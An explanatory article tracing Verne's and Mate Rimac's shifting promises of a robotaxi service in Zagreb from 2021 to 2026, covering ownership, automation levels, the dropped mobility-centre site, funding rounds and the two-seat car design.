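# Verne and Mate Rimac's promises of a robotaxi service in Zagreb, 2021 to 2026

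## The company, and what counts as a launch

Verne is a Croatian company that runs robotaxis in Zagreb, which are taxis driven by a computer system and ordered through an app. Mate Rimac, known for his electric sports cars, founded the company with two colleagues from his car group. Since 2021 they have announced one date after another for the start of a robotaxi service in the city. A paid service opened in April 2026. It uses Chinese cars and a driving system (the sensors, computers and software that drive the car) from Pony.ai, and a trained employee, called an operator, supervises each car from inside. In September 2026 Verne and Pony.ai began trial rides with no operator in the car. The same month Croatia's public broadcaster, HRT, reported in *Tvrtka Vern Mate Rimca vraća sav dodijeljeni novac* (2026) that Verne would return €89.7 million of public grant money because it had not met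 all its obligations.

Whether Verne has kept its promises depends heavily on what "launch" means, which depends on what the company set out to build.

### Founders and owners

Rimac, born in 1988 in Livno in Bosnia and Herzegovina, spent most of his childhood in Germany and moved to Croatia in 2000. He converted an old BMW to electric drive in a garage, and in 2009 he registered Rimac Automobili in Sveta Nedelja, just outside Zagreb. According to Rimac Group's published history, the firm's 2021 Nevera sports car has 1,914 horsepower and costs €2 million. The firm has since grown into a holding company, Rimac Group. One of its companies, Rimac Technology, makes batteries and drive units for other carmakers. The group also holds 55% of Bugatti Rimac. It kept that share when investors led by HOF Capital took over Porsche's stakes. Poslovni dnevnik's *Zaključena transakcija od milijardu eura*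 reported in September 2026 that the deal was complete. Rimac is president of the group and chief executive of Bugatti Rimac, as Rimac Group noted when he handed over the top job at Rimac Technology.

Adriano Mudri has worked with Mate Rimac almost from the start. Mudri was a designer at General Motors when they met in 2010, and he drew Rimac's first car, the Concept_One, on evenings and weekends, according to the German trade paper Automobilwoche. He later designed the Nevera, then left his job as the group's design director to become chief design officer of the robotaxi company. Marko Pejković, the other co-founder, also came from Rimac Group and is Verne's chief executive. In July 2021, Rimac Group's statement *Ursula von der Leyen visits Rimac* (2021) still introduced Mate Rimac as chief executive of both the robotaxi business and the car company. The start-up news site The Recursive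 later listed him as the robotaxi company's chairman.

Accounts differ on when the work began. Rimac first encountered self-driving in 2013, when a large German company asked his company, then about ten people, for a prototype and explained the idea only orally. He recalled in Total Croatia News' *Innovator Mate Rimac Shows Off One of Interesting First Projects* that until then he had found autonomous driving uninteresting. This was contract work, but the car site Autoblog dates the robotaxi effort itself to about 2018. Rimac Group's timeline puts the "incubation" of Project 3 Mobility, as the company was first called, in 2019, and The Recursive gives the same year for its founding. According to the 2021 statement, a first demonstrator vehicle followed in 2020.

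The best available founding date is 2019, though "incubation" does not necessarily mean registration. *Project 3 Mobility d.o.o. (Croatia)* (2025), a profile in the business database EMIS, gives the company's establishment date as 11 December 2025, but the profile was last updated two days earlier. That cannot be the founding date, because Rimac presented the company to the President of the European Commission in July 2021.

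The company stayed quiet in its first years. Rimac explained why in a 2021 conversation with TechCrunch, quoted by Autoblog. He said "so many PowerPoint companies" were announcing big things and not delivering, and he preferred to "under-promise, over-deliver". That same summer, his company named 2024 as the year for its robotaxi service in Zagreb.

Project 3 Mobility took the public name Verne, after the novelist Jules Verne, on 26 June 2024. Mobileye (2024), the Israeli company then supplying the driving system, named Rimac, Pejković and Mudri as the founders in its announcement that day. The legal entity is still Project 3 Mobility, so the older name still appears in documents about the grant.

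Verne is often described as part of Rimac Group, and Autoblog called it a division. The 2021 statement called it a sister company, which fits the ownership better. SeeNews' *EU approves 179.5 mln euro Croatian state aid for robo-taxi project* listed Mate Rimac, Rimac Group and the South Korean carmaker Kia among the owners, citing the Croatian court register. EMIS doesn't name the shareholders, but it puts the largest holding at 46.86%, which is short of a majority, the next at 20.97%, and the others at no more than 7% each. The Croatian company had 126 employees in 2024 and owns a research subsidiary in the United Kingdom.

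### Level 4 and Level 5

Engineers grade self-driving on a scale from 0 to 5 drawn up by the standards body SAE International. A taxi with nobody at the wheel needs Level 4 or 5. A Level 4 car drives itself without relying on a human to take over, but only in set areas and conditions, while a Level 5 car can do so anywhere and in any conditions a human could.

Suppose a passenger in central Zagreb wants to go to a house outside Delnice, a town in the mountains on the way to the coast, on a January night when snow covers the lane markings. A Level 5 car must be able to make the trip, because a competent driver with winter tyres could. A Level 4 car does not have to make it if Delnice is outside its service area or the car was not designed for snow. But a Level 4 car must not rely on the passenger for help, so if the weather turns while it is crossing Zagreb, it must bring itself to a safe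 stop.

A car's automation level describes what its makers designed the system to do, so the presence of an operator does not show whether the car is Level 4. A company can keep an employee in a Level 4 car for as long as it or the regulator wants one there.

In its decision approving the Croatian grant, the European Commission treated Project 3 Mobility's research as necessary "to develop the level 5 fully autonomous electric vehicle", according to the long quotation in *A Research Project Based on Collaboration with a Research Organisation*, from the legal publisher Lexxion. When the company showed its car in 2024, the trade site Safe Car News described it as Level 4. A Level 4 service can be limited to one fixed route in good weather, but a service that works only in parts of one city has not demonstrated Level 5, the highest level, however well it runs.

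### What a robotaxi service needs

When Verne introduced itself in 2024, it listed three parts of its service: an autonomous electric car, an app and specialised infrastructure (Balkan Green Energy News, *Rimac presents Verne*, 2024). It is more useful to count five, adding the driving system, which can come from a different company than the car, and permission to operate the service.

Verne designed a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals, but opened the service with different cars. The driving system has changed too, from Mobileye Drive in the 2024 plans to Pony.ai's seventh generation in 2026. The plan from early on was to buy this system from another company. The 2021 statement already listed an unnamed "autonomous software provider" among the partners, and in remarks quoted by Autoblog, Rimac argued that the driving system was perhaps not what would set robotaxi companies apart.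 This argument has some merit, since passengers notice whether a car is clean sooner than they notice who supplied its software. But buying the system also means that Verne relies on another company for the part a driverless service most depends on.

The infrastructure is mainly a depot, which Verne calls the Mothership. Staff there are to inspect, maintain, clean and charge every car daily, and Verne planned the first one next to its Zagreb headquarters. Auto Express' *Rimac boss hatches ‘mothership’ city mobility plan* mentions odour and dirt sensors that detect when a car needs cleaning, a job the driver does in an ordinary taxi. Passengers order the ride through the app and, in Verne's design, also use it to set the lighting, temperature and scent beforehand. Croatia told the Commission that Verne intended to operate the service itself and not to license its technology to others.

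A robotaxi service also needs legal permission, which a company cannot grant itself. When the government signed the grant agreement in 2023, Prime Minister Andrej Plenković said Croatia would be the first country to amend its laws for this technology, according to SeeNews' *Croatia's P3M to build robo-taxi plant under 535 mln euro project*, though Germany had changed its road traffic law for Level 4 cars in 2021. EU-wide approval covers at most 1,500 such cars a year, according to Popa (2026), *Europe's first truly driverless robotaxi is running in Croatia, on Chinese software*, while in 2021 the company hoped to export tens of thousands a year.

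Outside Zagreb, each country and city decides whether to permit the service, and Verne's public statements about expansion have been firmer than its paperwork. The Commission's 2023 decision recorded that the company had no concrete plans for other cities and could not plan them with any certainty. In 2024 Verne said it had signed agreements with 11 cities in the EU, the United Kingdom and the Middle East. In April 2026 it said it had begun permitting discussions with 11 cities in the same regions, so an agreement with a city was not a permit.

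### Five events that pass for a launch

A taxi service is open when all five parts work together, but a company can announce each part as it arrives, and a headline writer has only so many verbs. At least five different events can pass for the launch of a robotaxi:

- An unveiling, at which the company shows the car and nobody goes anywhere.
- A road test, in which the car drives itself on public streets, with or without an operator, and carries either no passengers or passengers on trial terms.
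- Rides for employees, who order the car through the app as a customer would.
- Paid rides with an operator, which any member of the public can book.
- Paid driverless rides, which any member of the public can book and which have no operator in the car.

The event at the Rimac Campus near Zagreb on 26 June 2024 was an unveiling. TechInsights' *Rimac Previews Verne Ride-Sharing Service* reported that the service "was launched on June 26, 2024", but added a few lines later that operations would start in 2026. MarkLines also called the event a launch in its headline, *Verne launches two-seater autonomous robotaxi in Croatia*. A reader who saw only the headline or the launch date could reasonably have thought the service was already running.

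Auto Express wrote before the unveiling that the company was already road-testing in Zagreb, and the Financial Times had reported in 2021, in a passage Autoblog repeats, that prototypes had been running for two years. Tests are progress, but they are weak evidence that a service is near, since the first paying passenger came five years after the Financial Times report.

Rides for employees matter because they can fulfil a loosely worded promise. According to Tech.eu's *Project 3 Mobility raises EUR100M for autonomous robotaxi development* (2024), the company told Croatian journalists in 2022 that a pilot service would be operating in Zagreb by the end of 2024, with autonomous vehicles on the roads and a ride-hailing app. A few cars carrying only the company's own engineers would have met that description.

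Paid rides with an operator in the car began in April 2026. Balkan Green Energy News' *Verne launches Europe's first commercial robotaxi service in Croatia* (2026) reported that operators would be on board during the early phase, and that driverless operation would need both regulatory approval and proof of safety and reliability. In the announcement, carried by eMove360's *Verne Robotaxi in Zagreb* (2026), Pejković presented this as the promised launch, saying, "We said we would launch in Zagreb in 2026. Today, we did." In August the rides also became available in Uber's app, a second launch that Popa's *Uber launches its first European robotaxi rides in Zagreb* (2026) reported. The operator was still in the car.

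In September, driverless cars supervised remotely began carrying passengers on a single 22-kilometre route between Verne's headquarters and the airport. Matanović (2026), in *Zagrebom od danas voze taksiji bez ikoga za volanom*, told readers of the daily Jutarnji list that taxis with nobody at the wheel were driving in Zagreb "from today". Sia (2026), in *Pony.ai, Verne begin fully driverless Robotaxi passenger trials in Zagreb*, called the rides trials. A report from the business site SEEbiz, *Verne i Pony.ai započeli potpuno autonomne testne vožnje robotaksijem u Zagrebu* (2026), said that they were not yet commercial and that the service area would grow over the following months. By the definitions above, this was a road test, though a much more impressive one than those of 2024.

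So in September 2026, Zagreb's paid rides still had an operator in the car, and its driverless rides were not commercial. Rimac had described a service that was both paid and driverless. An operator in every car has to be paid, which is the expense robotaxis are meant to remove, and outsiders cannot easily tell how often that person has to step in. The company had also planned a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals, where an operator would take up half the seats and be unable to steer. When Verne showed that car in 2024 and promised a service in 2026, it was in effect promising paid driverless rides. The service opened on time, in April 2026, but did not offer paid driverless rides.

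The company first announced a Zagreb start for 2024 and later for 2026. When the paid service opened in April 2026, the company said only that driverless operation would follow as soon as possible.

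## The 2021 promise of robotaxis in Zagreb by 2024

The 2024 date became public in the spring of 2021. On 23 May, the daily Jutarnji list reported that Rimac was taking the first step in a 3.4 billion kuna (about €450 million) project to set up a network of electric robotaxis in Zagreb. His company wanted to finish a "Mobility Centre" beside the river Sava by the end of 2022 and open the service by 2024. According to N1's *Zagreb to get robotaxi service* (2021), which relayed the report in English, Zagreb would be the first city in the world with such a service. It could not be the first, because the American company Waymo had opened a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix, Arizona, in October 2020. Two days after the Jutarnji list report, Balkan Green Energy News' *Rimac Automobili wants to introduce electric robot taxis in Zagreb* (2021) made the weaker claim that Zagreb would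 be "one of the first cities" with one.

Croatia's transport ministry had proposed an earlier version of the project in March for the country's recovery plan, a package of EU-funded investments for 2021 to 2026. Balkan Green Energy News' *Rimac is developing urban mobility ecosystem with autonomous electric cars for Zagreb* (2021) listed infrastructure for 2022, tests of the whole system for 2023, and series production of 700 cars for 2024, enough to replace a large share of Zagreb's taxis. The car was to reach Level 5, though no company had a Level 5 car in 2021. The schedule allowed about a year between the first full tests and a fleet of hundreds.

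### What the mobility centre was to contain

The site was a meadow opposite the Stjepan Radić student residence, at the start of Jarunska Street and close to the Adriatic Bridge. According to Rogulj in *New Rimac Project in Zagreb*, robotaxis would set out from there and return to recharge. Rimac said staff would charge, maintain and clean the cars at the centre, which would also have "a social role" as a pleasant place for people to learn about the technology and talk to experts. The plans therefore included a town square and a park as well as a garage and chargers.

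The Zagreb architects 3LHD won the design competition that July, as they announced in *First prize on the competition for the Mobility Center* (2021). They kept most of the trees on the site and placed a pavilion of square steel modules among them, with a new square to the north and a green roof that passers-by could climb. The pavilion contained charging stations, a car wash, a repair centre and a showroom.

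3LHD's *Mobility Center* gives the building's size as 1,358 square metres, on a site of almost 9,000. A parked car takes up roughly 25 square metres, including room to manoeuvre, so the building could have held about 50 cars if it had contained nothing else. The company planned a fleet of 700, so most of the cars would have had to park elsewhere and come in by turns.

### What Rimac said on 8 July 2021

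Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, visited Rimac's headquarters in Sveta Nedelja with Prime Minister Andrej Plenković on 8 July 2021. Croatia had picked the robotaxi project as one of those it would present to the Commission, which endorsed the country's recovery plan on the day of the visit.

The Croatian news agency Hina published Rimac's remarks from that day in English in *Rimac*. "A robotaxi prototype has been made, our guests saw it today," he said. The company still had to improve it and present it properly, "probably at the start of next year". He said "the idea" was to "launch that autonomous vehicle on Zagreb's streets" in 2024. "Our objective is to do that by 2024, together with all the necessary infrastructure," he said. He warned that if the project failed, "all the money that we invested and will invest will fall through", which he said was "hundreds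 of millions". He expected the robotaxi business to become much larger than his car company, but said that his company had not succeeded yet.

The company's written statement was more specific. Croatia Week's *Rimac targets Zagreb as world's first city to use his new Robotaxi* (2021) reported the next day that the company expected the "commercial phase" to begin "from the end of 2024". The company was negotiating with about 20 cities in Europe and the Middle East and had signed cooperation agreements with several. Rimac said in the statement that "our wish is for Zagreb to be the first city in the world" with the service. The company planned to spend €450 million before the commercial phase. This was the money that Rimac said would be lost, and €200 million of it was to come from EU funds.

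"I have seen the future of mobility here present in Croatia," von der Leyen said. She mentioned a presentation and a "concept", but it is unclear from her remarks whether she had seen a car that could drive itself.

### A target in the text, a certainty in the headlines

Hina's report was headlined "Robotaxis will be driving in Zagreb in 2024 already", but it opened by saying that the first robotaxis "could be tested" on the city's streets that year "if the project is a success". Total Croatia News published a version of the report, *Rimac*, that kept the headline almost word for word but left out the cautious opening. The May coverage had been as definite as the headline, with N1 reporting that Zagreb "will become" a robotaxi city in 2024.

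Rimac's own words, to "launch that autonomous vehicle on Zagreb's streets", could describe a road test or a taxi service. But he wanted all the necessary infrastructure in place at the same time, including a car wash and a showroom, which suggests a service because a road test would need neither. The written statement leaves little doubt that the company meant a service, since it refers to a commercial phase and to a service in Zagreb in 2024. Hina's "could be tested" therefore understated what the company had announced, although it turned out to be the more accurate forecast.

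The deadline also varied with the wording. A service promised "by 2024" should be open when the year begins, or at the latest during it. A commercial phase promised "from the end of 2024" could start as late as the last week of December, when even a short delay would push it into 2025.

Rimac presented 2024 as a target, using the phrases "the idea" and "our objective". The statement's "expected" and "our wish" were no firmer. He did not make the date conditional on anything specific, such as a change in traffic law or the arrival of EU money. The phrase "if the project is a success" comes from Hina's summary. In the remarks Hina quoted, Rimac talked about what failure would cost him but not how likely it was. Some listeners may even have found the warning reassuring, because a businessman with hundreds of millions at stake has a strong reason to deliver.

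Still, this target was more serious than a hopeful remark to a car magazine. The chief executive gave it on the day he showed the project to the head of the Commission, and the recovery plan the Commission endorsed that day included €200 million for the project. People in Zagreb could reasonably plan on the target being roughly right, although binding obligations came only later, with the grant.

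### The company drops the site near the Adriatic Bridge

The deadline for the mobility centre was the first to pass. In May 2021 N1 wrote that Rimac was "starting to build" it, but the City of Zagreb owned the meadow and the company had no right to build there. Project 3 Mobility asked the city to settle the matter. By law the city could grant the right only through a public tender and at a market price.

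This took until the autumn of 2022. The City of Zagreb's *Obrazloženje Prijedloga zaključka o raspisivanju javnog natječaja*, a memorandum explaining the proposed tender, set the starting fee at 821,000 kuna (about €109,000) a year for a 50-year right. The winner would also have to pay to move the water, sewage, telephone and power lines on the plot. Mayor Tomislav Tomašević proposed the tender to the city assembly in a letter on 30 August (City of Zagreb, 2022).

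The mayor's own party, Možemo!, and its allies then asked for amendments under which the builder would lay out the grounds as open public space, with greenery and no motor traffic, and maintain them at its own expense for the full 50 years, according to Možemo's *Prijedlog za izmjene Prijedloga zaključka o raspisivanju javnog natječaja* (2022). In September, the assembly approved the tender with the amendments the mayor had accepted, by 23 votes to 1 with 1 abstention, according to the Zagreb City Assembly's *Zapisnik 15. sjednice Gradske skupštine Grada Zagreba* (2022).

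That left less than four months to hold the tender, sign a contract and put up the building, so the company could no longer have met its deadline. In the end it did not bid.

In June 2023, Pejković told the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle that "the main reason" the company had stayed out of the tender was that, after "a detailed analysis", it had realised the site was "not the most suitable location". The Croatian business magazine Lider republished his answers in *Marko Pejković (Project 3 Mobility): Launching a commercial robotaxi service for users*. He did not say what was wrong with the site. The small building or the cost of the pipes and the park may have been part of the problem, but this is guesswork.

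The analysis came after the company had picked the plot itself and launched a design competition for it. The design had also gone well beyond a sketch by then, since 3LHD's list of contributors includes engineers who worked on the construction documents. The city's procedure was slow, but the city did offer the land. By 2024 the company was planning its first depot next to its own headquarters, and 3LHD still lists the mobility centre as a project.

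### Doubts in the press

Deutsche Welle pointed out that the centre should already have been standing under the published schedule, and wrote that the wait for Rimac's ventures had begun to create tension among the public. Some Croatian media also had doubts about his other businesses. One suspicion was that Rimac Automobili had concealed part of its annual accounts, but this became much less credible when the state financial agency Fina said that its own officials had made a mistake.

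Rimac answered the questions about the media and left those about the robotaxi schedule to Pejković. He complained that Croatian journalists lumped together different people's businesses and distorted facts. He said some of them expected to see "signed contracts, payments to our accounts, and blood cells of our customers".

Asked about the schedule, Pejković said that the company regarded the Commission's approval of the grant, which had come only days earlier, as the start of the main project activities. If the main work was only starting in June 2023, a service in 2024 was no longer realistic. It also means that the original date had depended heavily on when the public money arrived, which neither Rimac, in his quoted remarks, nor the company, in its statement, had made clear in July 2021. Pejković said the company was concentrating on keeping the final deadline unchanged, but that deadline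 was now 2025.

The news site Index.hr went further than Deutsche Welle, claiming that nothing had happened on the robotaxi project for two years and that there was not even a prototype. Anđelković (2023) repeated these claims in *Fleet of Rimac Robotaxis Coming by 2026, Says Boss*. Her article is dated 3 January 2023, but it must be from January 2024, because it discusses an interview with Rimac that the British magazine Autocar published in December 2023 (Page, 2023, *Croatian company will expand into 'mobility' with self-driving electric car*).

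The closest thing to a company reply is a LinkedIn post that Pejković had written the previous September, during an earlier argument over missed deadlines. He listed what the company had done so far and defended Rimac, saying he had not been involved in the project for years and was not to blame for the delays. Anđelković objected that court records listed Rimac as founder and chairman of the supervisory board, and that Rimac had seemed well informed about the project when he talked to Autocar. Even if others were running the project by 2023, the 2024 date was Rimac's. He had spoken as the company's chief executive in the July 2021 statement, a little over two years before the post.

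Taken literally, the claim from Index.hr is wrong. The architects were working on the mobility centre into 2022. When Mobileye announced that it would work with Project 3 Mobility, it said the company's team in Croatia and the United Kingdom had more than 240 people. Rimac said in 2021 that his guests had seen a prototype, and the Financial Times reported that year that prototypes had already been running for two years. But a large team is evidence of spending more than of progress, and an early prototype can be far from a working taxi. At the end of 2023, Zagreb residents could not yet look at the car, visit the centre or order a ride, so it is easy to see why the claim appealed to people.

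### What happened by the end of 2024

The public presentation took place on 26 June 2024, the date of Lider's *Rimac's robotaxi beautiful just doesn't respond to calls* (2024). Rimac had expected it "probably" at the start of 2022, so it was more than two years late. In December 2023 he told Autocar it would happen in early 2024, and it missed that date by some months.

The 700 cars did not appear either. The robotaxi factory was still under construction in September 2025, according to Lider's *Robotaxis Arrive in Europe in 2026* (2025). The magazine added that if Rimac had kept his 2021 promise, people in Zagreb would have been riding in robotaxis for a year by then. That slightly overstates the delay, since a service that opened at the very end of 2024 would have been running for about nine months.

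No service ran in Zagreb in 2024, with or without an operator in the car. The more modest pilot service the company announced in 2022 also missed its opening date. The commercial service began only in April 2026, as IntelliNews' *Croatia's robotaxi project faces scrutiny over €89.7mn EU funding* (2026) noted. That was more than a year after the latest date the 2021 announcements could have meant.

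Hina reported more cautiously that the first cars "could be tested" in Zagreb in 2024, and only this version of the promise may have come true. Auto Express reported shortly before the June 2024 presentation that the company was already testing on the city's roads. But Verne announced only at the end of March 2025 that it had begun mapping and test-driving on Zagreb's roads, so any tests in 2024 were probably limited.

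## The dates move to 2025 and 2026, and investors come in

In June 2023 the company's chief executive, Marko Pejković, promised a commercial service in 2025 instead of 2024, and by December the company was planning for 2026. It also looked for private investors in these years but raised less money than its 2021 plans required.

### The 2025 deadline

In the interview where Pejković explained why the company had dropped the site near the Adriatic Bridge, Deutsche Welle also asked him whether anything was running late. He called the launch of a commercial service in 2025 "the most important and final segment of the entire project", according to Lider. He said some steps could move because the company was developing everything from scratch, but it was focused on keeping the date for the first customers.

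There is a good reason to run a project this way, since passengers lose nothing if a depot is three months late and the service still opens on time. But it also makes the promise harder for outsiders to check. When the company can move any of the earlier steps, they can't treat a missed step as a warning, and they learn of a delay only when the service fails to open. The mobility centre, for example, was already overdue.

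Pejković also described 2025 as the year "stated in the deadlines you refer to", although it was not the original plan. The loosest wording from 2021, "from the end of 2024", was within weeks of 2025.

The new deadline gave the company at most two and a half years to show the public its car, build a factory on which work would "soon begin", produce the cars and open a depot elsewhere. In his published answers, Pejković did not make the date conditional on anything, such as a change in the law or raising more money.

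No service opened in 2025. The paid service began a little over three months after the deadline, a much shorter delay than for the 2024 target. However, its cars had operators on board, and Deutsche Welle had been asking about driverless taxis.

### The 2026 date, and no reason for it

In Autocar's issue of 20 December 2023, Page reported that the company would show its robotaxi in early 2024 and planned to have it in commercial operation by 2026. The online version, *Rimac to launch bespoke robotaxi service by 2026*, cited a timeline on the company's website that put the service in Croatia by 2026 and in Germany and the UK a year later. *Hypercar Maker to Introduce Self-Driving Taxi* (Hope, 2024) covered the interview on 3 January, as did Autoblog.

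In June 2023 the company promised to open in 2025, and it later moved the opening back to 2026. The article by Anđelković carries the wrong year, 2023 instead of 2024, which makes it look as if the company promised 2026 first and then brought the opening forward.

Anđelković also attributed the date to Rimac. Page quoted him saying the service "could change the way people move around cities", but presented 2026 as the company's plan. Rimac may have given the year in the interview, or Page may have taken it from the website. Where Page got the date makes little difference to who was responsible for it, because Rimac gave the interview to talk about the project and the company kept repeating the date.

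In the spring of 2024, Auto Express found a full launch "scheduled from 2026" on the company's website, which would miss Pejković's deadline. The phrase "by 2026", read strictly, could still have meant the last days of 2025, which would have met it.

So the company had moved the opening by a year within six months, and it does not appear to have explained why. Neither the reports on the new date nor Anđelković's account of Pejković's LinkedIn post from September 2023 gives a reason, so any explanation is a guess. The late approval of the grant cannot be the whole explanation, because Pejković already knew about the approval when he promised 2025. A shortage of private money is more plausible, since the company closed its first large investment round only in February 2024. The factory or the car may also have been behind schedule.

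After that, the launch date stayed at 2026. When Rimac unveiled the car in June 2024, the Italian news agency ANSA (2024) reported that the service would start in Zagreb in 2026. In December 2025 the company planned to open in the spring, according to Croatia Week's *Zagreb set for robotaxi launch in 2026 as 60 prototypes tested*, and the service opened in April 2026.

The 2027 date for Germany and the UK has not yet arrived. In October 2026 Verne spoke of expanding to other European cities and said tests were already under way in some of them. *Volan ostaje, vozača nema* (Mrazović, 2026), a report for the news agency Hina, mentions neither country.

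### Rimac's reason for saying little

According to the Autocar article, the company kept quiet about its car because it wanted to stay "under the radar" until it had a product to show, and so avoid "underdelivering". It was already secretive in 2020, when the South Korean journalist Woo reported in *Kia Motors Launches Secret Project... Strategic Investment in 'P3 Mobility'* that its website had almost nothing on it. The company had written there, "We cannot disclose what we are creating," adding that it was "very innovative and cool".

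The policy worked for the car's design, because nobody could hold the company to a design it had not shown. At the end of 2023 the public knew little more than Rimac's remark that the vehicle was "a car but a completely different type".

But missing a date is also underdelivering, and the company kept announcing dates. The article that explained its silence included three new ones: an unveiling in early 2024, a service in Croatia by 2026, and services in two more countries a year later. A company trying to under-promise would have named no year, or one that left plenty of time to spare.

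Some weeks before the unveiling, Rimac spoke at the Financial Times' Future of the Car Summit. According to Auto Express, he told the audience that a schoolgirl using his service could have a better experience than "the billionaire in the Rolls Royce". He thought most start-ups in the field were "doing it wrong" and described their vehicles as toasters. He also wanted to arrive in each city with a large number of cars and the depots to look after them.

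He could hardly have avoided giving dates. The company was asking for a public grant, which comes with a timetable, and private investors want to know when a business will start to earn money. This is also a reason for some caution about the dates, because a company that is raising money has an incentive to name an early one.

### Private money from 2019 to 2026

Verne has published running totals of its private funding, but not the size of most individual investments. In the table, "raised" means the company has reported having the money.

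| Date | Private money | Status |
|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | Kia's first stake: 4.2 billion won (about €3 million) | Paid |
| February 2024 | About €100 million in total | Round closed |
| December 2025 | More than €104 million in total | Raised |
| March 2026 | Uber's investment, sum undisclosed | Announced; Uber was an investor by October |
| September 2026 | More than €140 million in total | Raised |
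| October 2026 | More than €150 million in total | Raised |
| October 2026 | A "significantly larger" round, sum undisclosed | Announced only |

Woo found Kia's stake in the carmaker's business report for 2019. The robotaxi company had assets of 4.1 billion won at the end of that year, slightly less than Kia had just invested, which suggests that Kia's money made up most of its assets. Woo concluded that the investment had created the company. The company had fewer than 50 research staff and was exchanging employees with Hyundai Motor Group, to which Kia belongs.

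The sum was small for a carmaker. Hyundai and Kia had put more than twenty times as much, about 100 billion won, into Rimac Automobili in 2019. Woo could only suggest a link between the two Croatian companies, because both were in the Zagreb area and had the same Korean backers. A Kia official would confirm only the investment.

Some money may also have come through Rimac's car business. The Financial Times reported in 2021 that part of a €500 million funding round for Rimac Group would go to robotaxi work, according to Autoblog, whose summary does not give the amount. Adding that money to the totals in the table would probably count it twice, because Rimac Group is listed among the robotaxi company's investors.

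#### The round of February 2024

In February 2024 the company closed its Series A, the usual name for a young company's first large round of outside investment. Balkan Green Energy News' *Project 3 Mobility secures EUR 100 million for autonomous electric robotaxi* (2024) reported the news on 8 February. The new investor that attracted most attention was TASARU Mobility Investments, which belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund. It was TASARU's first investment outside the kingdom. The company also listed these backers:

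- Rimac Group
- Kia
- Neurone, an investment group focused on advanced technologies
- Elaf Auto, a company based in Qatar
- SiteGround, a web-hosting company
- Infinum, a Croatian software company

The company announced that the round brought the total from private investors to "approximately €100 million", wording reproduced in *Project 3 Mobility raises €100 million to develop autonomous driving ecosystem* (Edwards, 2024). That total includes Kia's money from 2019 and anything else that came in before the round, so the round itself must have been smaller, though the company did not say by how much. The round is still often described as worth €100 million. The Robot Report, for example, gave the whole sum as Series A funding and wrote that TASARU had led the round.

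It is also unclear who invested in the round. The company's text, as Edwards gives it, dates Kia's investment to "previous stages of development" and lists the others as supporters. Balkan Green Energy News reported that SiteGround, Infinum and Rimac Group also backed the earlier stages. TASARU's part is better documented, since it announced that it had signed a binding agreement to invest, according to the Saudi news site Ajel (Ajel's *TASARU Invests in Next-Generation Technologies in Mobility Sector*).

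TASARU exists to build up Saudi Arabia's car and mobility industry, so it probably wanted more than a financial return from its investment. The robotaxi company had been talking to cities in the Middle East since at least 2021.

Pejković saw the result, "in such a challenging environment for start-ups", as a sign of confidence in the company. He said the company would keep raising private capital over the next two years, as the project needed it. That spring, Auto Express noted that the company still needed more money to bring its cars to other cities.

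#### Slow growth, then Uber

Little more investment followed at first. In December 2025, 22 months after the round closed, the company said it had raised more than €104 million in private funding, Croatia Week reported. That was about €4 million more than the approximate figure from February 2024, far less than a second round would have raised.

Under its 2021 budget, the company had to raise €250 million from sources other than EU funds. Four months before the service opened, private investors had supplied about two fifths of that sum. Including the €89.7 million it had drawn from the grant, the company had received about €194 million of the planned €450 million. Loans may have covered some of the gap. The company also opened the service without its own car in production, which is probably the main reason it could start with so much less.

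The next large investor was Uber, which entered through the partnership that brought Pony.ai's cars to Zagreb. The companies' joint release of 26 March 2026, *Verne, Pony.ai, and Uber Partner to Launch Europe’s First Commercial Robotaxi Service*, stated that Uber "intends to invest in Verne". Pejković said a little more firmly in HRT's *Vern to launch Europe’s first commercial robotaxi service in Zagreb* that Uber "will also invest". The Next Web (2026) noted that the amount was undisclosed.

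In *Europe*, published in the trade newsletter EVwire, Juurikas (2026) thought the company needed the money and called the investment a "necessary evil" that had probably come at the right time. He thought it was either a condition for a second large round or a partial replacement for one, depending on how the company's talks with other investors were going. This was his opinion, but the small increase since February 2024 supports it.

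By 1 September 2026 the private total had passed €140 million, according to a company statement in Glas Slavonije's *Verne* (2026). That was about €36 million more than in December. Uber's money may well account for much of the increase, though existing investors could also have added to their stakes. On 13 October Mrazović put the total at more than €150 million. The difference could be new money or rounding, since "more than €140 million" could also describe €149 million.

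Pejković told Hina in October that the driverless rides Verne was testing had nothing to do with the grant and that private money paid for them in full. Private money may well pay for all of the present service, but the €150 million he said this project had attracted is better understood as everything investors have put into the company since 2019. The project cannot have attracted all of it, because more than €104 million had arrived by December 2025, before the company announced its partnership with Pony.ai, and the investors of February 2024 had backed a company that was developing its own car.

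In the same interview, Pejković announced a new funding round that would be "significantly larger". He did not give a sum, and it is not clear whether he meant larger than the 2024 round or than the whole €150 million. He said that existing investors Uber, Kia and the Saudi fund were ready to put in more, and that new ones wanted to join. This confirms that Uber had invested by then. But the round had not yet started, and readiness to invest is a weaker commitment than the binding agreement TASARU had signed.

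Pejković said the new capital would pay for expansion into other cities. If Verne still plans to open in Germany and the UK in 2027, it will probably have to close the funding round quickly.

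## The two-seat car without a steering wheel

For most of this time, Verne was developing its own car, a small electric two-seat hatchback with sliding doors and no steering wheel or pedals. No paying passenger has ridden in one yet, although when Verne presented it in June 2024, people in Zagreb had good reason to expect that they would soon be able to order one as a taxi.

### Two seats and a 43-inch screen

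Adriano Mudri, who designed the car, said it has two seats because nine out of ten rides carry only one or two people. A two-seater could therefore serve most trips and still offer "unmatched interior space in a compact-sized vehicle", he said in the trade magazine Automotive Interiors World. The car site Motor1 took the figure to mean taxi rides, while N1's *Rimac presented the Verne robotaxi* (2024) applied it to journeys in general, and it is plausible for both.

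But a taxi company also gets calls from groups of three or more. A family of four would need two of these cars, and if the children are small, a parent has to sit in each. Waymo doesn't have this problem because it fits its driving system to ordinary Jaguars, as the car site Carscoops pointed out in a comparison of the two companies.

Leaving out the driver's controls gave Mudri room for an interior "less automotive and more like a living room". The seats recline fully and face a 43-inch screen, which shows films or information about the ride. Passengers adjust the car's systems on a separate touchscreen, and a physical switch between the seats starts and stops the ride. Verne claims that the car has more space than a Rolls-Royce. The doors slide so that they don't swing out into traffic. According to a Carscoops headline, the car has no windscreen wipers.

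Because the car has no steering wheel, an operator could not take over. Verne therefore can't open a service with it until the driving system is good enough for driverless rides and the law allows a car that no human can steer.

### A day on one battery

Rimac said the car "must last the day without recharging" and that its battery was enough for 14 hours of city driving (Miličić, 2024). The battery holds 60 kilowatt-hours, about as much as an ordinary electric family car's.

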